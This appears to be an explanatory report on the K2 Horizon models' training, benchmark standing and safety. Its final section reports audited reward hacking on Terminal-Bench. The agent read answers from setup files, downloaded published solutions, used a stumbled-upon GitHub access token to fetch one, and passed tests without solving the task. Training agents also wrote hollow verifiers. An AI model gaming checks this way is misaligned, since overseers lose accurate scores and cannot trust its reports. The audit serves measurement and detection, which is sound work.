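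RL can make a model more reliable at tasks it already solves sometimes, or extend the range of tasks it can solve at all. It raised the knowledge-work specialist's success rate on a single attempt from 73.3 to 89.3 percent. The share of tasks the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose less, from 90.7 to 98.1 percent. Most of the gain was therefore in reliability, although the share of tasks it never solved also fell from 9.3 to 1.9 percent. *Jais 3* reports a similar pattern for its models with 3.7 billion or more parameters. For its 0.9B model, however, the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 44 points, so RL seems to have taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

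### When to say "I don't know"

The instruction-following specialist also practised declining to answer. On a factual question with a reliable answer, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.25. If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns c on average, so it pays only when

c > 0.25

At 40 percent confidence, answering earns 0.40 on average and declining earns 0.25. At 10 percent, declining is better. The threshold for answering, 25 percent, is low enough that a model that was 30 percent sure of everything would do best to answer every question, even though it would get 70 percent of them wrong.

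But half of the factual questions in this training had no reliable answer, often because they depended on a particular product or an unstated date. Declining those earned 1 and any answer earned 0. If u is the probability that a question is of this kind, and c is now the chance of being right if it isn't, then

answering earns (1 − u) × c

declining earns u + 0.25 × (1 − u)

and answering pays only when c > 0.25 + u ÷ (1 − u). With u at 20 percent, the threshold rises to 50 percent confidence. Once u is above about 43 percent, declining is always better. The model therefore has to learn to recognise unanswerable questions as well as judge its own knowledge.

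RL alone had a small effect. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, the starting model declined 15 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and the specialist declined 21 percent. That share rose to 35 percent after merging and 75 percent after SFT.

### Merging five models into one

The specialists all started from the same checkpoint, so the team could combine them parameter by parameter. This took a few minutes and needed no further training. Averaging their changes, the simplest method, would have shrunk any change that only one specialist had made. If only the search specialist had changed a certain parameter, by 0.010 for example, averaging that with four zeros would leave a change of 0.002.

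Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, call this problem "signal dilution". They studied three 7-billion-parameter agents and found that RL had changed 3.2 percent of the parameters in the coding agent, 46.2 percent in the tool-use agent and 54.3 percent in the one trained for long texts. Reducing the changes unique to one agent to a third of their size made that agent much worse at its own task. Their method, RAM, divides only by the number of models that changed a parameter:

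merged change = sum of changes ÷ number of specialists that changed the parameter

The search specialist's change then stays at 0.010. If a second specialist had changed the same parameter by 0.004, the merged change would be 0.007. IFM used this rule for the routers, the sub-networks they choose between, and the normalisation weights.

Every token passes through the attention matrices and the shared sub-networks, so all five specialists had changed them. To combine these changes, the team used a method from *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026). Any matrix can be described by a set of input directions, a matching set of output directions, and a strength for each pair. Zhu and colleagues found that RL rotates the directions but hardly changes the strengths, whereas SFT changes both. Their method keeps the original strengths and combines the rotations, weighting them to avoid double-counting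 those that several specialists share. The K2 Team checked the finding about RL on the flagship, and restoring the original strengths lost a median of only 1.4 percent of a specialist's change to each matrix.

The table gives scores in percent from *K2-Horizon*. "Specialist" means the one trained for the skill being tested.

| Test | After mid-training | Specialist | Merged model | Released, after SFT |
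|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | Different scale |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | Not given |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
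| AA-Omniscience, declined when not correct | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 74.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal work) | 37.8 | No specialist | 46.1 | 70.2 |

The merged model scored 4.5 points below the specialist on τ³-Banking, losing about a third of the specialist's gain. It scored half a point lower on Humanity's Last Exam and beat the specialists on everything else. On BrowseComp, it gained nearly three times as much as the search specialist, perhaps because skills from the other domains also help with searching. It also improved on Terminal-Bench, although none of the specialists had trained on related tasks.

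This is good evidence that the merge worked. It doesn't show that the method was better than its alternatives, because *K2-Horizon* gives no scores for plain averaging or for a single model trained on all five domains.

### Learning to wait

In the final stage, the team trained the merged model on 330 billion tokens of examples, generated mainly with two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The team kept failed attempts in the first 280 billion tokens. It then lowered the learning rate and trained on another 50 billion tokens of only successful attempts.

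The team tracked how the model's behaviour changed on Terminal-Bench, where the model works as an agent in a live terminal through a program called Terminus-2. A command can hang or run for minutes without showing output.

| On Terminal-Bench 2.1 | After mid-training | After RL and merging | Released, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Attempts with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | Under 1% |
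| Responses rejected for their format, per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

In an interrupt loop, the agent tries to stop or exit something in at least five turns in a row. After mid-training, 62 percent of the turns inside these loops repeated the previous turn's commands exactly. RL cut that share to 0.3 percent, but the agent still got stuck almost as often, varying its commands instead of repeating them.

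The model learned from its SFT examples to wait when a command was slow, which is usually the right response. In the Terminus-2 examples used for SFT, the agent waited in 70 percent of the turns that followed unchanged output. In the terminal examples from the last stage of mid-training, the agent waited in none of the 446 such turns. RL had included no Terminus-2 sessions, so the model had few opportunities to discover that waiting worked.

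The released model also takes fewer turns, averaging 24.9 per attempt compared with 43.6 after mid-training. It spends a smaller share of its turns checking its work, and it more often reads files before changing them.

### What does it mean that imitation helped most?

SFT added 24 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with 8 from RL and merging. SFT also brought the larger gain on τ³-Banking and Humanity's Last Exam, and in declining to answer. Among the tests with comparable scores for all stages, BrowseComp was the only one where RL and merging clearly contributed more.

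Part of the Terminal-Bench gain comes from the model's familiarity with Terminus-2, the test's software. Terminus-2 rejects responses that don't follow its format, and the merged model had been losing more than three turns per attempt this way. The SFT examples used the same program, so the 24 points probably overstate how much better the model became at terminal work in general. This familiarity can't explain the 12-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which involves no terminal.

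IFM's mid-sized models provide another clue, because the team gave them SFT but no RL:

| Model | Post-training so far | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ³-Banking | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B, merged | RL only | 46.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| 32B | SFT only | 62.6 | 24.1 | 25.2 |
| 36B-A4B | SFT only | 58.6 | 26.8 | 25.2 |

Both mid-sized models beat the merged flagship on all three tests, with less than a tenth of its total parameters. Most of what the K2 Horizon models can do as agents therefore didn't require RL. The finished flagship scores higher than either mid-sized model, but it is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much RL contributed to its final scores.

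To find out, IFM would have to give the mid-trained flagship the same SFT without doing RL first. This test would be cheaper on the 7B, whose 250 billion tokens of SFT would cost about $22,000 in GPU time by the usual rule of thumb, not counting the extra arithmetic for long texts. An outside lab would also have to generate its own examples with IFM's programs.

When a model learns by imitation, its examples are normally only as good as the teacher's work. IFM tried to get around this with an advisor, a model that sees the reference solution and prompts the teacher to look again when it is about to submit flawed work. With advised second attempts, the share of tasks with at least one successful example rose from 54 to 73 percent, though some of those attempts would have succeeded without advice. RL can improve a model beyond the available teachers, but it contributed less to K2 Horizon than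 imitation did.

### How the smaller models differ

| Model | Reinforcement learning | SFT | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B | Five specialists, merged | 330 billion tokens | None |
| 32B and 36B-A4B | None | 270 billion tokens | None |
| 7B and 3.7B | Specialists, merged | 250 billion tokens | Training against repetition |
| 0.9B | Mathematics and coding in turn, then two specialists, merged | None | Learning from several teachers |

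For the 7B and 3.7B models, the coding specialist started from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics, which worked better than starting from the mid-trained model. Post-training took 14.1 days for the 7B and 13.2 days for the 3.7B, about as long as for the flagship.

The 0.9B model needed a different approach. When the team applied its mathematics recipe to a late mid-training checkpoint, the model's outputs became too predictable and its scores fell. The team alternated between mathematics and coding instead, and the model began to improve at mathematics again after a round of coding. The team then trained and merged two specialists, one for science and mathematics and one for following instructions. It used on-policy distillation instead of SFT. In this method, a model writes its own answers and learns to match its teachers' probabilities for each token.

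### Endless repetition

Small reasoning models sometimes repeat a phrase such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until they run out of space. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* explains that a stuck model tends to fall back on common words, and each repetition makes the next more likely.

IFM attributes the loops in its small models to long-horizon training, but imitation of a teacher model may be partly responsible. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that larger models loop less, and that models trained on a teacher's output often loop even when the teacher rarely does. IFM had already filtered looping examples out of its training data, so its models probably didn't simply copy the loops.

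To reduce looping, the 7B and 3.7B went through a short training stage called Final Token Preference Optimization, which targets the token that starts a loop. In Liquid AI's version, a program looks for a passage that occurs at least four times and finds the first token of the first repeat. It then collects up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions. Training makes these alternatives more likely at that point while changing the other probabilities as little as possible. This reduced the share of looping responses from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9 to 1 percent in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

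The method comes from *Antislop* (2025), which compares it with DPO, a common way of training on preferred and rejected answers. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with the new method learned to prefer the chosen token in nearly all cases with little damage, but with DPO it began to deteriorate substantially once it did so in about 40 percent of cases.

IFM says the stage removed almost all runaway responses from the 7B and 3.7B models and left scores on standard tests unchanged. The Terminal-Bench score improved most, because a single endless response can stall a whole task. *K2-Horizon* does not give loop rates from before and after the stage, but *Jais 3* reports that the same treatment cut the average rate in the Arabic models from 13.8 to 1.2 percent. The Arabic 0.9B model had looped most, in 31.1 percent of its responses, and its rate also fell to 1.2 percent.

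## How capable is K2 Horizon compared with other models?

K2 Horizon's 375B flagship is good at using software tools but weaker at expert-level science. It was behind several other open-weight models at release. The 3.7B and 7B models have a better claim to lead their size classes, though not on every test.

### What the tests ask

*K2-Horizon* compares the flagship with seven other models on 17 tests, most of which give the model tools and a job that takes many steps. In GDPval-AA, the model has a command line and web access and does tasks from 44 occupations. Judges compare its files with another model's without knowing which model made which, and the results become an Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale,

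chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

The flagship is rated 1,441, and GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, is rated 1,498. The flagship should therefore win about 42 percent of comparisons between the two.

In τ³-Banking, the model works in customer support at a financial company. It has to find the relevant rules in a large, disorganised document collection and take the right steps with the company's software. Toolathlon-Verified has 108 tool-use tasks with up to 100 steps each, and SWE-Atlas-QnA consists of questions about large bodies of code. SciCode has 80 laboratory problems, divided into 288 programming tasks.

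Other tests measure knowledge and reasoning more directly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, experts with doctorates score 65 percent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, while skilled non-experts score 34 percent even with web access. CritPt has 71 research-level physics problems, and AA-LCR has questions about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

### The flagship and its rivals

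The scores below are percentages, except for GDPval-AA. Of the other models, the first four are open-weight, from Z.ai, MiniMax, Thinking Machines and NVIDIA, and the last three are closed, from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 375B / 23B | 753B / 40B | 428B / 23B | 975B / 41B | 550B / 55B | | | |
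| GDPval-AA (rating) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,234 | 1,162 | 1,569 | 1,503 | 1,584 |
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 25.3 | 26.2 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Apex-Agents (professional work) | 24.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 31.7 |
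| MCPMark (tool use) | 67.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 45.7 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 72.8 | – | 83.5 | 77.1 | 44.4 | 83.3 | – | 84.7 |
| WildClawBench (varied agent tasks) | 50.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 52.3 | 34.2 | 50.4 | 60.0 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| SciCode | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 53.6 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 25.5 | – | – | – | – |
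| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 38.7 | 48.8 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| CritPt | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| AA-LCR | 76.0 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct | 23.0 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 41.6 | 22.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 40.1 |
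| AA-Omniscience, declined when not correct | 74.7 | 73.7 | 81.6 | 32.3 | 70.3 | 7.4 | 10.2 | 60.6 |

The flagship comes first among these open models on Toolathlon-Verified and SWE-Atlas-QnA. It comes second on eight other scores, including CritPt, where GLM-5.2 scored more than twice as high. The flagship's Terminal-Bench score falls to 66.9 when the K2 Team counts cheating as failure.

GLM-5.2 beat the flagship on 14 of the 17 scores available for both, but it has twice as many parameters. MiniMax M3 is a closer match, with the same number of active parameters. The flagship won 10 of its 18 comparisons with MiniMax M3, mostly in agentic work, while MiniMax M3 did better in web research, science questions and long documents. The flagship also beat Nemotron 3 Ultra on all 17 scores available for both, with less than half the active parameters.

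The K2 Team writes that the flagship approaches closed frontier models on agentic tasks. It won 10 of 47 comparisons with the three closed models across all the tests, and three of those wins came from declining to answer on AA-Omniscience. The team takes that result as a sign of "strong factual grounding", which is misleading because the flagship has much less factual knowledge than GPT-5.6 Luna, though it is also much less likely to give a user a wrong answer. Out of 100 questions, the flagship would answer 23 correctly and about 19 wrongly, and decline the other 58. GPT-5.6 Luna would answer 43 correctly and 53 wrongly.

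### How fair are the comparisons?

For K2 Think, the team had reported scores for some rivals that were far below those reported by the rivals' developers. This time it relied more on outside results. According to the flagship's Hugging Face page, the rivals' scores come from Artificial Analysis where available and otherwise from IFM's own tests. The flagship ranks first on two tests, but neither is in Artificial Analysis's index, so IFM probably tested the rival models itself on both.

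Some of the leads are also too small to mean much. If a test has n tasks and a model solves a share p of them, then

standard error ≈ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Each model's score on Toolathlon-Verified has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, or somewhat less when both models attempt the same tasks. The flagship's 5.4-point lead over GLM-5.2 is therefore only weak evidence that it is better at these tasks. It leads GPT-5.6 Terra by half a point, or about half a task. On WildClawBench, which used only 29 tasks, it also beat GPT-5.6 Luna by half a point.

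IFM ran its own models at high effort, their highest setting. It compared the flagship with Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 at their maximum settings, but with Terra only at "high", though Terra has a maximum setting too. On BrowseComp, IFM cleared the flagship's context whenever it reached 95,000 tokens, while the rivals' scores come from their developers' own setups, so the BrowseComp scores are a poor guide to which model searches best.

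K2 Horizon can't read images, so IFM used only the text tasks in Apex-Agents and WildClawBench. This is a reasonable way to compare how models handle text, but the scores don't reflect K2 Horizon's disadvantage in work that includes scans, charts or screenshots.

Which models are included in the comparison matters more than any of these settings. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek V4 models, although IFM used models from both families to write the flagship's training examples. It also leaves out Qwen3.8-27B, which appears only in the comparison for IFM's 32B model.

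### A 27B model that beats the flagship

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model with about a fourteenth of the flagship's total parameters. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of three K2 Horizon models and two other open-weight models.

| Test | K2 Horizon 32B | K2 Horizon 36B-A4B | K2 Horizon 375B | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse Glimmer 30B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
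| τ³-Banking | 24.1 | 26.8 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 23.5 | 9.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 70.2 | 79.8 | 51.7 | 44.9 |
| SciCode | 37.9 | 38.9 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 43.6 | 35.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 33.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.8 | 80.8 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| CritPt | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| AA-LCR | 68.0 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
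| AA-Omniscience, correct | 18.2 | 18.8 | 23.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 | 18.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, declined when not correct | 69.7 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 69.7 | 18.1 | 49.5 |

Qwen3.8-27B beats IFM's 32B on seven of the nine scores, often by a wide margin, and ties it on another. It also beats the flagship on six. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen's weights take up about 54 gigabytes and fit on a single H200, while the flagship's take up 758. Anyone who wants a capable open-weight model and doesn't care about the training data would usually be better off with Qwen.

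MBZUAI described the 32B as "among the most capable dense models for local hosting". That claim is defensible for the finished model, which beats Muse Glimmer on five of nine scores, but the model available in September was the unfinished "Stage1" version. Besides its 36.6 on Terminal-Bench, the Stage1 version scored 30.2 on SciCode and 22.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, according to IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-Stage1-FP8*. The flagship and the 36B-A4B had the same scores in September as in November.

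The 36B-A4B beats Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of about the same size, on six of nine scores and ties it on one. IFM also says on the model's page that the 36B-A4B outscores models up to 15 times its size. The claim refers to Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the 36B-A4B beats on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench but trails on the other seven scores.

*K2-Horizon* also reports that both mid-sized models outscore GPT-5.6 Luna on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench. For this comparison the team ran Luna at medium effort, and it scored 17.7 and 53.2. In the comparison with the flagship, Luna ran at maximum effort and scored 31.1 and 80.9, higher than either mid-sized model.

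### Are the small models the state of the art?

At launch, MBZUAI claimed state-of-the-art results at 0.9B, 3.7B and 7B. It called the 7B the best model under 10 billion parameters and said the 3.7B had the best reasoning under 4 billion. The scores below, in percent, mostly support the first claim and partly support the second. The Granite models come from IBM.

| Test | K2 Horizon 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.2 8B | K2 Horizon 3.7B | Qwen3.5-4B | Granite 4.2 3B |
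|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 25.8 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 67.0 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 50.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72.4 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 41.2 | 32.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 39.7 | 25.8 | 13.9 |
| SciCode | 33.6 | 27.5 | 30.4 | 25.8 | 16.1 | 24.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 64.5 | 55.8 | 69.7 |
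| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 14.9 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.6 | 80.6 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 55.9 |
| AA-LCR | 68.0 | 65.3 | 43.3 | 58.0 | 61.0 | 24.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 80.2 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 77.8 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 61.6 | 57.2 |

Each K2 model leads its group on eight of the 11 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the 3.7B fixed more of the 500 software problems than Qwen3.5-9B did, and the gap is far too large to be chance. On GPQA Diamond, the 7B scored 5 points below Qwen3.5-9B and the 3.7B scored 8 below Qwen3.5-4B, so "best reasoning" holds only for some kinds of reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 12B, which is over the 10-billion-parameter limit, also scored higher than the 7B on SciCode.

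The evidence for the small models is weaker than for the flagship because it's less clear how IFM tested the rivals. IFM let its small models write up to 500,000 tokens per problem on the AIME and LiveCodeBench tests, and a rival with a tighter limit would be at a disadvantage. Different models may also have graded the rivals' answers. IFM graded its 7B and 3.7B models with GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and GLM-5.2 on AA-LCR, while Artificial Analysis (2026) began using GPT-5.6 Luna for both tests in August.

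The 7B also improved after the launch. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* gives earlier scores of 70.6 on SWE-bench Verified, 39.1 on Terminal-Bench and 73.3 on HMMT. In the November report, the Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam scores for both small models come from later checkpoints, after the training to stop endless repetition, so each model's column mixes results from two versions.

For the 0.9B, MBZUAI claimed the best mathematics, reasoning and tool use of any model its size:

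| Test | K2 Horizon 0.9B | MiniCPM5-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 43.6 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 79.9 | 65.2 | 16.5 | 75.6 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 68.0 | 60.6 | 35.4 | 67.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 54.9 |
| AIME 2026 | 48.5 | 40.4 | 0.2 | 38.8 |
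| HMMT February 2026 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 22.7 |

The claim is right about mathematics, where the 0.9B model solves nearly half of a competition exam and also beats a model twice its size. But its lead in tool use is under 3 points, and its score on GPQA, a test of science questions, is barely above the 25 percent that guessing would give.

### Artificial Analysis's ratings

The best independent check is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The firm gave the flagship a score of 47 on launch day, 30 points more than its predecessor, in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Part of that jump reflects a change in the index. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks, for which K2 Horizon had a great deal of training and the previous K2 models had little.

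Two weeks earlier, Qwen3.8-27B had scored 52, as Willison noted, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were a point higher, and Claude Opus 5 had led the index in August with 63. At its release, the flagship was 5 or 6 points behind several open-weight models and at least 16 behind the best closed one. The closed models in IFM's comparison are also not their developers' strongest, so a model can match Luna on a test and still be behind the frontier.

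Artificial Analysis later replaced most of the tests in the index with harder ones. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, on which the flagship had done fairly well, no longer count. By late October the flagship's score was 31, according to the company's *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, though the model had not become worse. The median for large open-weight models on the new index was 18.

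The same page has measurements of cost and speed:

| Measure | K2 Horizon 375B | Median of large open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written to complete the index | 130 million | 140 million |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 119 | 75 |
| Wait for the first token, seconds | 17.4 | 2.2 |
| Price per million input / output tokens | $0.00 / $0.00 | $0.30 / $1.15 |

On short responses, the flagship's long wait cancels out its higher speed. It would finish before a model with the median wait and median speed only on responses longer than about 3,100 tokens, including reasoning.

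The price of zero comes from the only provider listed, and it can't reflect what the model costs to run. IFM recommends a server with eight H200s, which would cost $24 an hour at $3 per GPU-hour. For comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that a task from the index cost $0.21 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5.

### Finding errors in mathematics papers

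IFM also built its own test, MathErrataBench, to measure how well models review mathematical research. The model reads the source text of a preprint and lists the problems it finds, giving the location, type and severity of each. The test uses 200 preprints, mostly on numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximate calculation.

To find real errors, the team looked at corrections that authors had made in later versions of their own papers. Most of the 717 known issues, which exclude typos, came from these corrections. One is a theorem in which the error of a method shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, although working through the formula gives only the third power. The team rated 47 issues as serious, meaning that fixing them would take an essentially new proof or a much weaker result, or that no fix was known.

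| Model | Issues found | Serious issues found | Papers with every issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 68.1% | 17.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | 36.8% | 63.8% | 14.0% |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 35.7% | 55.3% | 12.0% |
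| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 57.4% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 57.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

The flagship ranked eighth of 11 models overall and tenth on serious issues, though it found only one fewer serious issue than the two models just above it. IFM had not trained it for this task. It found 41 percent of the issues in theorems and proofs but only 27 percent of those involving misleading prose, such as a claim of faster convergence than the analysis proves. Most of the models also did worse on misleading prose.

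The scores measure only how many known issues a model finds. The team doesn't penalise false alarms, because a model may report a real error that the authors never corrected. This favours models that report many issues, and GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 per paper while the others reported 2 to 7. A referee checking all 15 might prefer a shorter list. The team also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash at medium effort and the rest at maximum effort, so those three might be able to do better than their scores in the table.

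### Where K2 Horizon stands in December 2026

The mathematics test includes newer models that the main comparison lacks, and they widen the gap. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2, found 16 percentage points more of the issues than the flagship. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 was practically level with Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, on Artificial Analysis's index.

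The flagship scores 31 on the revised index, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Meta's low-cost Muse Ember, which both score 36 according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in November, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

How far the flagship trails the best models depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 solved 80.4 percent of the tasks, about 10 points more than the flagship, and took fewer than half as many turns. When reviewing mathematics, the flagship found fewer than half as many issues as GPT-6 Astra. It is a solid open model, about one tier below the best open-weight models and two below the best closed ones. Most of the stronger open models come without their training data, so it may still be the strongest model whose pre-training data people can download.

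### Is anyone using it?

There is little public evidence that people are using K2 Horizon. MBZUAI named four companies that would offer the models at launch, but Artificial Analysis listed only one provider for the flagship in October. The hosting company Baseten lists the 0.9B model, but a listing doesn't show that customers use it. MBZUAI named no customers in its announcement. The clearest example of work built on K2 Horizon is Jais 3, a family of Arabic models that is one of IFM's own projects.

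## Do the models cheat on tasks, and how safe are they?

The K2 Team audited the Terminal-Bench 2.1 results of K2 Horizon's flagship model and judged that about one pass in 20 came from exploiting the test rather than doing the work. In the team's safety tests, the flagship reliably refused openly harmful requests in conversation but was much easier to misuse when it worked as an agent.

### Cheating on Terminal-Bench

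Reward hacking means passing a verifier without solving the task as intended. *K2-Horizon* reports an audit of the 712 attempts behind the flagship's score of 70.2 percent, eight on each of 89 tasks. The flagship passed 500 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then read the full record of each pass, along with the task, the reference solution and the verifier's output, and classed 24 passes as reward hacking. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 66.9 percent. All 24 came from 10 tasks, which suggests that a few badly protected tasks caused most of the reward hacking.

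In eight of the passes, the agent read the expected answer in the task's setup files. In five, all on the same task, it copied the fix from the public code of the open-source project the task was based on. In another five, it used other files that revealed the answer, such as a project's history. In four, it downloaded the benchmark's published solution, and in the last two, it made the tests pass without solving the task.

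In one case, the agent had to recover records from a damaged database and accidentally deleted the file it needed. It came across an access token for GitHub, the code-sharing website, then found the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded the solution. It wrote "Jackpot!" in its reasoning. The word appears in four of the 500 passes, and the judge flagged all four. In each, the agent still carried out the recovery or other procedure itself but succeeded only because of the leaked information.

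The Terminal-Bench team says agents most often cheat by finding solutions on the internet, but only nine of the 24 cases in IFM's audit clearly involved outside sources. Cutting off the internet would therefore have prevented fewer than half of them. The Terminal-Bench team plans to have a model check every passing attempt submitted to its leaderboard.

The count also depends on the judge. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared model judges with human reviewers on programming tasks that were easy to cheat on, and found the judges highly effective in unambiguous cases. Borderline cases are harder, and the audit has several, since an agent that looks at a project's history may just be doing what a programmer would do. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) described models' ability to detect reward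 hacking as understudied, and introduced a test of it with 517 agent records and 54 categories of exploit.

*K2-Horizon* gives no error rate for its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the judge caught only half of the cheating, the true score would be 63.5 percent. IFM could estimate the error rate with Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 labelled attempts at Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, 154 of them clean.

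In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from the makers of the coding tool Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. That is far higher than 4.8 percent, but the two rates are weak evidence of which model is more inclined to cheat, because SWE-bench Pro uses real bugs that people have already fixed, which makes the answers easier to find. IFM ran its own SWE-bench Pro tests without giving the agent internet access, which removes one of the main ways to find the fixes.

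### Cheating during training

IFM had similar problems when it used agents to build practice tasks. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B turned changes to real programs into coding exercises, and wrote the working environment and verifier for each one. The team accepted an exercise only if its verifier rejected the original program and accepted the reference solution. In the first runs, the agent often met this condition without writing a real test. Some of its verifiers checked only that the solution's files were present.

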